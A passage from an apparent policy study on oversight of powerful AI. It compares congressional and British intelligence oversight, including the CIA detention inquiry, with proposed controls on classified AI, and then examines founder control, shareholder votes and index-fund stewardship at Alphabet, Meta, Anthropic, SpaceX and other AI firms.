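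Congress also controls the budget, though largely in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives one public total, a request of $81.9 billion for the main intelligence programme. The detailed amounts are in a classified annex that has the legal status of public law. Any senator may read it under the committee's rules.

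### Police patrols and fire alarms

In the early 1980s many scholars thought Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress had sensibly preferred "fire alarm" oversight to "police patrol" oversight because it takes legislators less time and effort. In police patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative to find and deter violations. In fire alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

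Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, they may spend months on violations that bother nobody, whereas a complaint comes from a voter who will be grateful for help. The people who complain also do much of the work of finding the problem. And a patrol covers only a sample of what an agency does, while complaints can come from people harmed by any of its actions.

Secrecy keeps most of the people who would raise an alarm from learning that something is wrong. Residents near a factory can smell pollution that a lax regulator has allowed, but people don't know when an agency is reading their messages. According to the political science site Good Authority, Congress can usually rely on think tanks and interest groups for information it lacks, but it doesn't have that help on intelligence. Legislators are left with patrols, meaning their own routine checks on agencies,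 which McCubbins and Schwartz expected them to avoid.

Legislatures can still learn about problems in secret agencies in a few ways. Journalists publish leaks, and inspectors general investigate agencies from inside. Suppliers can also draw attention to a problem, as Anthropic did when its contract dispute with the Pentagon became public. Employees may take complaints to the intelligence committees, but they need security guidance on how to do so, and officials have sometimes been slow to give it. The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would require inspectors general to provide this guidance within seven days. Senator Ron Wyden supported an amendment to broaden protection for whistleblowers, but the Senate intelligence committee rejected it 9 to 8, on party lines.

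### Why committees patrol so little

In *Eyes on Spies*, the political scientist Amy Zegart found that Congress oversees intelligence much less than it oversees other policy areas. She attributes this mainly to electoral incentives, since few voters care about intelligence and a member who oversees it well cannot tell them about the work. Counts of activity are an imperfect measure of oversight, because one closed briefing may achieve more than several public hearings, but the lack of electoral reward would be a problem under any measure.

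Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress also weakened its own oversight by limiting its expertise and its control of budgets. House rules generally restrict members to about eight years on the intelligence committee, so they must leave soon after learning the subject. The Senate dropped its limit after the inquiry into the September 2001 attacks recommended doing so.

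The intelligence committees authorise spending, but separate appropriations committees provide it. An agency that dislikes a condition set by the intelligence committees can lobby the appropriations committees instead. Both chambers have repeatedly refused to give the intelligence committees power over appropriations, as Mother Jones (2009) reported. Members guard their committees' powers, and those who control the budget have no reason to give that control away.

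The majority party controls what the committees discuss. In May 2026 Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified annex. Both concerned activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the filing deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling by 9 to 8. Wyden replied that he had filed five days ahead and could not recall such a refusal in over twenty-five years on the committee. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill but could not tell the public what the activities were. Most of their fellow Democrats supported the bill, which passed the committee 14 to 3, so an outsider has no good way to judge whether the two were right.

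### The Senate inquiry into CIA detention

The CIA's secret prisons were the hardest test of this system. After September 2001 the agency detained suspected terrorists abroad, and from August 2002 it subjected some to waterboarding (a form of near-drowning) and other brutal methods. It first briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees in September 2002, after interrogators had started using the methods. It did not brief the committees' other members until 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

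In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Senate Intelligence Committee staff read the written records of the taped sessions and found treatment far harsher than the CIA had described. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study of how the CIA had treated its prisoners, whether the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence, and whether the agency had told the truth about them to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

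President Barack Obama had ended the programme that January, so the inquiry could not stop it. The report took five years and nine months to reach the public. The CIA made the inquiry's staff work in a building it had leased in Virginia, where contractors screened more than six million pages before handing them over. Republicans withdrew in 2009 after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation. Because of that investigation, CIA officers would not give interviews, so the staff relied on documents and transcripts of earlier interviews. Critics have faulted the report for this ever since, with some justification, although the documents were often the CIA's own accounts of what it had done.

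The committee understood that the CIA would stay out of the staff's part of the computer network. In 2010 hundreds of documents disappeared from that part, and the committee received an apology. The staff also came across drafts of an internal CIA review, written for Leon Panetta, then the agency's director, that supported some of their harshest conclusions. When the CIA officially disputed those conclusions in 2013, the staff took a printed copy of part of the review to a safe in the Senate.

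In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, that CIA personnel had searched the committee staff's computers to learn how they had obtained the drafts. The CIA's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. The CIA's inspector general also referred the search to the department, which declined to pursue either case. In July the inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. Brennan, who had publicly denied the hacking accusation, apologised. A review board he appointed recommended against punishing the five employees.

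On 9 December 2014, after months of negotiation over what to black out, the committee published a 525-page summary. The full report, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, remains classified. The committee concluded that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly by the CIA's own standard. It also found that the methods had not been effective and that the agency had repeatedly misinformed the rest of the government. The CIA admitted serious failings but maintained that its detainees had provided useful intelligence.

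Nobody at the CIA is publicly known to have faced charges or lost a job because of the inquiry. The Justice Department had closed its criminal investigation in 2012 without prosecuting anyone. In 2006, a court had convicted one CIA contractor, David Passaro, of assaulting an Afghan prisoner who later died. John Kiriakou, a former officer who had confirmed the waterboarding on television, went to prison in 2013 for giving a reporter a covert colleague's name. Discovery was eventually almost complete, but an officer looking back on the episode would put the expected penalty in the deterrence condition close to zero.

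### Britain's committee

The United Kingdom gives its government more control over the people who oversee its secret agencies. The Intelligence and Security Committee dates from 1994 and became a committee of Parliament in 2013. The prime minister nominates its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can remove material from its reports. The committee mostly examines operations after they have ended.

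The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated the same period as the Senate. Its 2018 reports found 232 cases in which British personnel supplied questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected mistreatment. But the government would not let it question the officers involved, and the committee ended its inquiry early. The Senate got no interviews either, but it had far more documents, and its members did not owe their places to the president.

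Prime ministers can also delay the publication of reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. Johnson did not clear it before the general election of 12 December, and it appeared only in July 2020. A week before it was published, the committee's new members chose Julian Lewis as chair over Johnson's preferred candidate, and Johnson expelled Lewis from the Conservative group in Parliament. One advantage of the British system is that the committee's reports are usually unanimous, which makes them harder to dismiss as partisan.

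### The case for the committees

Successful oversight is hard to study because it tends to stay classified, whereas failures are revealed by leaks. If a president drops a bad plan because eight legislators would strongly oppose it, scholars can't count that as a success. One probable success became public in 2004, when *Time* reported that the Bush administration had scaled back a secret plan to influence Iraq's election after legislators objected, above all Nancy Pelosi, the House minority leader. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that the administration had carried on through people outside the government. If so, the success was much smaller.

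Research on Congress in general is also more positive about oversight than Zegart's. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, the legal scholar Brian Feinstein finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. Neither result transfers easily to secret agencies, because closed hearings can't embarrass officials the way public ones do. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* records the view that overlap between committees is useful because more committees mean more awareness, although others think it leaves the intelligence committees weak.

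Even the detention inquiry produced an official account based on the agency's own records, which voters could not have done alone, and in 2015 Congress limited all American interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. Donald Trump promised as a candidate to bring back waterboarding but did not do so as president. His defence secretary's opposition may have mattered as much as the law, but the law made a return harder. The committees seem better at preventing abuse from being repeated than at stopping it the first time or punishing those responsible. That helps a good deal with a practice such as torture, which a government can abandon, but much less if the first abuse gives a government lasting control.

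### What oversight of classified AI would need

Legislators who oversee classified AI would need its test results, notice of large training runs and important uses, staff who understand the technology, and a way to withhold money. American law provides some of this. The table compares the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which is in force, with the Senate committee's intelligence bill for 2027. Congress usually attaches intelligence bills to the annual defence bill, and the House and Senate still had separate versions of the defence bill in mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

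| Need | 2026 defence act | Senate's 2027 intelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | None for Congress | None for Congress |
| Test results | Pentagon must design a common assessment by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028 | Agencies must list tests done, and tests still needed, for each novel use |
| Notice of training runs | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Notice of uses | Notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons policy | Classified report every 180 days on novel uses planned for the next year; a review of AI in lethal targeting |
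| Power over money | Limits funds for one military data network until a plan arrives | Classified spending schedule |

The staff shortage may be the easiest gap to close. Each intelligence committee has a few dozen staff to cover eighteen agencies. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, and cut committee funding by a third. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, calculates that this funding has never recovered in real terms. A member briefed today on a frontier model is in much the same position as Senator Rockefeller in 2003, unless someone with clearance can explain what the tests did and did not measure.

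Access to the test results themselves matters because summaries can mislead. The CIA's briefings on interrogation sounded reassuring, and only the underlying cables showed otherwise. For AI, the equivalents would be full evaluation results and logs of what AI agents did. The Senate bill directs the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, to consider rules for logging AI agents' actions, but does not require them.

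The 2026 act leaves a bigger gap in oversight. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold show that the Pentagon must assess only "major" systems, defined as those that have at least 500 users a year and are not used solely for research or testing. They suggest that the exclusions may cover the Pentagon's most advanced work. A decisive AI capability could easily be excluded, since the most powerful system might have a few dozen users and officially be under test for its first months.

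The act also created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for very advanced AI, due to start by 1 April 2026 and report by 31 January 2027. The committee has no budget or staff of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed. They also quote a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Legislators who want the committee to slow anything down will have to keep asking about it.

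The Senate bill's reports on novel uses of AI are the most promising of these measures. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, lists them among his amendments. Under the text before the U.S. Congress, agencies would have to report uses they are still considering. The reports would cover capabilities missing from an agency's existing inventory, uses that break a restriction in that inventory, and uses that government policy already treats as high-impact. But an agency could conceive and begin a new use between two reports. The president would not have to sign anything, and purely military uses would be exempt, much as the rules on covert action exempt traditional military activities.

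Congress could borrow from Hughes–Ryan and forbid spending on specified uses of AI, such as searching Americans' private messages, unless the president signs a finding first. It could do the same for training runs above a set size. The 2026 defense authorization act already limits funds for a network linking the armed forces' sensors and weapons until the Pentagon supplies a framework for measuring progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Requiring a finding would need support from members who also want the agencies to use more AI. The House intelligence committee's 2027 bill would greatly increase spending on access to frontier models, ExecutiveGov reports. The same bill would give the intelligence inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI,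 audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

An executive can evade a ban on spending. In 1984 Congress cut off military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, and White House staff kept them supplied with foreign donations and profits from arms sales to Iran. The operation needed aircraft and crews, and it began to be exposed in October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane and captured an American on board. Such a ban would be even easier to evade if an agency already had the AI model and needed almost no extra money to misuse it.

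## Shareholder votes and founder control

Shareholders can sometimes dismiss an AI company's chief executive, a power that voters and legislators lack even though they can regulate the company. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board chooses and oversees the chief executive. Each share usually carries one vote, so the largest shareholders have the most say.

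Shareholders who object to what a company is doing have four options:

- They can vote against directors at the annual meeting.
- They can file a shareholder proposal, a resolution that an investor puts to fellow shareholders at that meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that wins.
- They can sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.
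- They can sell their shares, which ends their say and passes their votes to the buyer.

A lawsuit can give a shareholder with very few shares a lot of power. Richard Tornetta, who held nine shares in the carmaker Tesla, challenged the enormous pay package Tesla granted Elon Musk in 2018. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled it after finding that Musk had controlled the board's process. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 and awarded Tornetta one dollar, as the National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) recounts.

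Founders who want to raise money without giving up control can use dual-class shares, a structure with two or more classes of shares, some of which carry far more votes than others for the same economic stake. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX, which all develop advanced AI, have such structures. Outside shareholders at all four can still sell their shares, but they have lost most of their power over directors and proposals. At SpaceX, they have also lost most of their power to sue.

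### The votes at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which do not trade on the stock market. Class B makes up 6.9% of all shares but has 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet gives its staff Class C shares as part of their pay, so these awards give no votes to the employees who know most about its AI.

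Alphabet (2026) held its annual meeting online on 5 June. A group of investors led by NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services proposed that the company move to one vote per share within seven years. The board opposed this on the grounds that the existing structure gives it strategic flexibility and that shareholders have other safeguards. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results that the company filed with its regulator, shows 3,847 million votes in favour out of 12,370 million:

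3,847 ÷ 12,370 = 31.1%

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how the founders voted. The usual method assumes that all 8,358 million Class B votes went against the proposal, and takes them out of the total:

3,847 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 95.9%

The proposal's sponsors did the same calculation for the 2025 vote and got 98%, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI.

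The estimate relies on an assumption about how Class B holders voted, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Page and Brin alone have 52.7% of all votes, or about 7,474 million. If both voted against equal voting and every other Class B holder voted for it, support among the Class A votes cast would be about 74%. If all the Class A holders who did not vote had opposed the proposal, the 96% estimate would drop to about 66%.

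The same method reverses the result on executive pay. Alphabet's pay programme won 80.75% of the votes, but an estimated 40.7% with Class B shares excluded. Shareholders get an advisory vote on pay only every three years, so they cannot vote on it again until 2029.

Meta's shareholders voted on a similar proposal in 2026, and 26.5% of the votes supported it. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that the founder controls 60.8% of Meta's votes, which leaves 39.2% for outsiders. If Mark Zuckerberg cast all of his votes against the proposal and every outsider voted, outside support was 26.5 ÷ 39.2, or about 68%. If some outsiders did not vote, the true figure would be higher, because outsiders would then have cast less than 39.2% of the votes. Glass Lewis also concludes that most independent shareholders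 at both companies wanted equal votes.

Outside shareholders therefore agree on what they want and cannot get it, since only the founders can vote the founders' control away.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, separates voting power from financial stake even more. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, sets out five classes of stock. The board figures in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

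| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three of the seven directors | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors | None |
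| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. Both stakes would shrink slightly if the banks sold the extra shares available to them. Neither company can use its Class N shares to vote for directors, but both have leverage as suppliers.

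The founders' share decides shareholder proposals as well as the election of three directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven co-founders can determine how it votes. Under the terms that Anthropic filed in October, if the founders cannot form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic warned in the filing, Class A holders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

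The trust is meant to stop the founders, or profit-seeking investors, from running the company entirely as they like. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were in office when the company listed: Neil Shah, a global health executive; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees, so shareholders have no say in who they are. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so an outsider would struggle to judge whether the trustees have done their job.

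The trust's control over its majority is also limited. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and send the decision to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders, sits on that committee. Because the trust has a majority of only one, employees could end up deciding who controls the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

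Giving employees this vote is sensible, since they know far more than investors about what the company's systems can do. But they are not independent, because Anthropic pays them and many own its shares.

Much depends on whether the trustees are willing to act. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no clear rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. A legal power may also have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within days after staff and investors revolted.

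Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. This makes it harder for investors to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, which excludes the other people the company affects. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

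If the founders' share lapses, ordinary shareholders will gain some influence, but slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Only about a third of its seats would therefore come up for election each year. The trust's share does not expire, and the trust would continue to elect the majority of the board.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk

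SpaceX, which has owned the AI company xAI since February 2026, sold shares to the public in June on terms that leave outside shareholders less power than those at Anthropic have. Public investors could buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk has 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten.

The National Law Review reports that Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*, notes that the 85% in SpaceX's filing is his share before the offering, but expects little change. That seems right. SpaceX raised $75 billion at $135 a share, so it issued roughly 556 million new shares with one vote each. On the published figures, Musk's Class B shares alone have more than 50 billion votes, so the new shares would reduce his voting power by less than one percentage point.

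Musk can therefore win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. SpaceX's rules also allow only Class B shareholders to remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of the Class B votes. As long as he kept that Class B majority, he could keep both jobs even if he sold enough shares to lose his majority of all votes.

Shareholders who cannot outvote Musk will also find it hard to sue. SpaceX requires them to take claims to binding arbitration, before a private arbitrator instead of a court, and bars class actions, in which many small investors combine their claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, had decided in September 2025 that such clauses are compatible with federal law. SpaceX was the first company to use one in a major public offering.

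SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which limits suits further by letting a company block derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares. SpaceX has done so. At the offering's $1.77 trillion valuation, 3% was worth more than $53 billion. Tornetta, who owned nine shares, could not have sued under such a rule. A shareholder who met the threshold would still have to show something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law to hold a director or officer liable. An honest but reckless decision to deploy an unsafe AI system might not meet that standard.

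Large investors complained about these terms before the sale. The California state employees' pension fund and the financial controllers of New York City and New York State wrote to Musk on 13 May. Tully (2026), in *'It's crazy'*, found that the filing SpaceX published a week later contained every provision they had criticised. The shares still rose 19% on their first day of trading. Investors dislike founder control, but evidently they will still buy shares in a company they expect to grow.

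### The SEC's plan for shareholder proposals

SpaceX has also adopted limits on shareholder proposals, as Texas law allows. A Texas company can require anyone who makes a proposal to own $1 million of its shares or 3% of the votes, and to seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Under the usual federal standard, the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held only $2,000 of shares for three years can generally have a proposal included in the voting materials that the company sends to all shareholders.

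On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind that rule. State law and each company's own rules would then determine which proposals a company must include. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency, that many of the original reasons for it have not held up, and that investors now use it for purposes it was never meant to serve. It also argues that the rule forces the SEC to make judgements about state law and discourages states from writing their own rules. A second change would let companies cast the votes shareholders have entrusted to them on more of the proposals left out of the official materials, although individual shareholders could opt out.

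Defenders of the rule reply that it is the only affordable way for a small investor to reach the other shareholders. Without it, the investor might have to pay for a separate campaign to collect votes. They also worry that managers will exclude proposals they find embarrassing, and the last two years at Amazon suggest that this worry is reasonable. In 2025 Amazon asked the SEC's staff to let it exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, the sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. For 2026 the SEC stopped reviewing most such requests. Amazon told it that seven proposals were excludable, and none of them reached the ballot, although no regulator had checked whether they deserved exclusion.

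The rescission is still a proposal, and the rule remains in force unless the SEC's commissioners adopt a final version of the rescission. The SEC allowed 60 days for public comment after official publication. Losing the rule would not change the results of votes at Alphabet and Meta, because the founders can already defeat any proposal, but it could remove the evidence that most outside shareholders disagree with them about equal votes.

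### The argument over founder control

The best defence of founder control at an AI company is that directors can accept the financial losses caution may bring if their jobs do not depend on ordinary shareholders. A company may need to delay a profitable model, spend more on testing than its rivals do, or turn down a customer. Anthropic lost classified work after it insisted on limits to how the Pentagon could use its models. Ordinary shareholders whose investment lost value might replace the directors responsible, or find a buyer for the company who would drop the limits.

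Founder control also seems to have served investors fairly well. According to Ritter's data, American technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies are best placed to insist on keeping control, and those companies might have done just as well without it. The figures also measure only what shareholders earned, not how the companies treated anyone else.

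Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against permanent founder control in a 2017 law review article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They accept that a founder may know better than the market how to run a young company, but argue that this advantage fades as the business and its technology change, while the harm from being unable to remove a poor leader grows. They favour a clause that ends the special voting rights after a set number of years. The National Law Review gives the recommended range as seven to fifteen years after a company goes public. In June 2026, Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that even investors who admire Musk should worry about a structure that frees him from all constraints.

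The returns Ritter reports are compatible with Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, because they cover only the early years, when founder control should work best. But an expiry date on founder control would help less with AI than with most products. A seven-year limit starting at Anthropic's listing would end in November 2033, and a company could gain a decisive AI capability and misuse it long before then.

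Bebchuk and Kastiel also object that founders can sell most of their shares and keep their votes, so that they make the decisions while other people bear most of the losses. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, and the founders' share will keep its 50.1% of the votes when they do. At a company with a safety mission, a founder with less money at stake is less tempted to put profit ahead of safety, but also has less to lose if the company is punished for an abuse, so both G and L in the deterrence condition are smaller. That founder is then guided mostly by conviction and reputation, and outsiders have to hope that the convictions are good.

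Founder control allows a company to be cautious but doesn't make caution likely. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. Shareholder pressure can't fully explain that position, because the founders were about to have the votes to ignore it. Anthropic would still face competition from other laboratories even if it had no outside shareholders. The safety argument for founder control is weaker still at SpaceX, where the same kind of control protects one man and there is no independent trust.

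### Would outside shareholders vote for caution?

The case for taking control away from founders would be stronger if other shareholders were likely to use it to make AI safer. Their votes so far give little sign that they would. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis.

Investors have probably changed their minds less than the fall suggests, because the mix of proposals also changed. In 2026 the number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time. Support for resubmitted proposals was much steadier. A request for a report on the risks of misusing data to train AI won 12.4% support at Alphabet in 2025 and 12.3% in 2026. At Meta, support for the same request rose from 9.9% to 10.2%. At Amazon, support for a report on how AI data centres would affect the company's climate targets fell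 from 20.1% to 18.4%.

Founder votes explain part of the low support at Alphabet, but not most of it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* applies the same estimate to every proposal on the ballot:

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | All votes | Without Class B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
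| Give the audit committee formal responsibility for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Every AI proposal would have failed even if the founders had not voted. Amazon has no special class of founder shares, and its best-supported AI proposal still got less than a fifth of the vote.

These were also modest requests. Most were for a report, and none in the table was for Alphabet to delay a model or give up revenue. Shareholders who won't vote for a report on misinformation seem unlikely to vote for a costly pause. Glass Lewis offers a more charitable explanation, that investors leave such matters to boards unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a workable remedy. If so, they might support a well-drafted safety proposal after a serious accident, but that would be too late if the harm were irreversible.

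Shareholders could also have some influence without winning a vote. In October 2025 Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance, which met once that year. Alphabet later cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on the audit committee's duties. It may have created the committee partly because it expected questions from investors, although the voting results don't show this.

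A more basic reason to doubt that shareholders would restrain an AI company is that they receive most of the gain from a profitable abuse and bear most of the company's penalty if the abuse is discovered. They have a financial reason to object when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, but then the deterrence condition already gives the company a reason to refrain. If the gain is larger, a shareholder who cares only about returns would want the abuse to continue. Grant and Keohane expected the same of shareholders in firms that profit at outsiders' expense.

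Equal votes would do more good where managers and shareholders have different interests. A chief executive might use a powerful model for personal or political ends while the company paid the fines and lost customers. Shareholders would have a strong reason to remove that executive, but at SpaceX they could not. Shareholders who also own shares in many other companies might object to an AI company that harmed those investments, although it is less clear that the funds voting on their behalf would.

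## Index funds as shareholders of AI companies

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage funds that own roughly 20% of the American stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*. Much of that money is in index funds, which hold every company in a list, such as the S&P 500, in fixed proportions. Savers in these funds take the gains and losses, but the managers usually cast the shareholder votes.

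All three are large shareholders in five companies that build advanced AI or supply its chips and data centres. The table gives their stakes at dates between late 2025 and May 2026. The Microsoft figures come from *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, a market data page. Similar services supplied the figures for Amazon (PortfolioSavvy), Alphabet (Simply Wall St) and Meta (Blarkad's *Meta Platforms, Inc*). Nvidia (2026) reported the stakes of its two largest holders, and State Street's stake in Nvidia is an estimate from dollar values on HoldingsIntel.

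| Company | Vanguard | BlackRock | State Street | Combined stake | Combined votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9.7% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Amazon | 7.9% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Nvidia | 7.3% | 7.4% | about 4% | about 19% | about 19% |
| Alphabet | 7.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 18.0% | about 8% |
| Meta | 7.9% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 18.2% | about 8% |

The last column is lower at Alphabet and Meta because the founders' shares carry extra votes. The Alphabet estimate assumes that the managers hold its voting and non-voting shares in the same proportions as other outside investors. This assumption fits the 3.5% of votes that Alphabet attributes to Vanguard. Nvidia's figure for Vanguard covers only one subsidiary, so the true total is probably higher. The managers cannot vote every share they manage, because some clients keep their votes. Amazon (2026) reports that BlackRock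 had voting power over about 90% of the Amazon shares it managed at the end of 2023.

At Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, no founder can outvote the other shareholders. BlackRock and Vanguard each hold about twice as much of Nvidia as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has 3.6%. Nvidia's rules let shareholders who have owned 15% of the company for a year call a special meeting, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street could reach that threshold together.

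### Voting and private talks

An index fund has promised its investors that it will track an index, so it cannot sell a company's shares just because it dislikes what the company is doing. In Hirschman's terms, it has voice but no exit. It can vote at the annual meeting and talk privately with directors and executives, but boards know they need not fear that it will sell.

Companies commonly hold private talks with their large shareholders. Amazon told shareholders that since the start of 2025 it had met 66 of its 100 largest outside investors, and that its lead independent director had joined meetings with the owners of more than 22% of its shares. Most of them preferred to discuss subjects other than executive pay, such as strategy, performance, and environmental and social issues. A large investor may learn more from these meetings than from an annual report, but outsiders can't tell whether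 anyone asked about AI safety or whether Amazon changed anything as a result.

### What a manager earns from a better company

Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, argue that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to the people who run them. Suppose a manager's funds hold 8% of an AI company and charge 0.05% a year, and the manager's pressure adds $10 billion to the company's value:

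Gain to the funds' investors: 8% × $10 billion = $800 million

Extra fees for the manager: 0.05% × $800 million = $0.4 million a year

If those fees continued forever and the manager discounted future income by 10% a year, they would be worth $4 million today. A manager that cared only about profit would therefore not spend $5 million on a campaign that would make its customers $800 million.

Hedge funds often take around 20% of the profits they make. A fund that owned 1% of the same company would earn $20 million from the same improvement. For this reason, Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) thought activist hedge funds, which buy shares to change a company, had substantially better incentives than index fund managers, though they did not expect hedge funds to solve the whole problem.

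Fund managers also have a reason not to oppose executives, because companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans and a manager that opposes them may lose that business. AI makes oversight more expensive, since it takes specialists to judge whether a company has tested a model properly, and each manager has thousands of other companies to watch.

The legal scholars Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon reply in *The New Titans of Wall Street* that this calculation leaves out competition. Investors can leave an index fund at any time for an actively managed fund, whose manager picks shares and can sell those of badly run companies. An index manager can keep up only by improving the companies it already holds. At a fee of 0.05%, a manager whose customers moved $100 billion to rivals would lose $50 million a year in fees, far more than the $0.4 million in the example.

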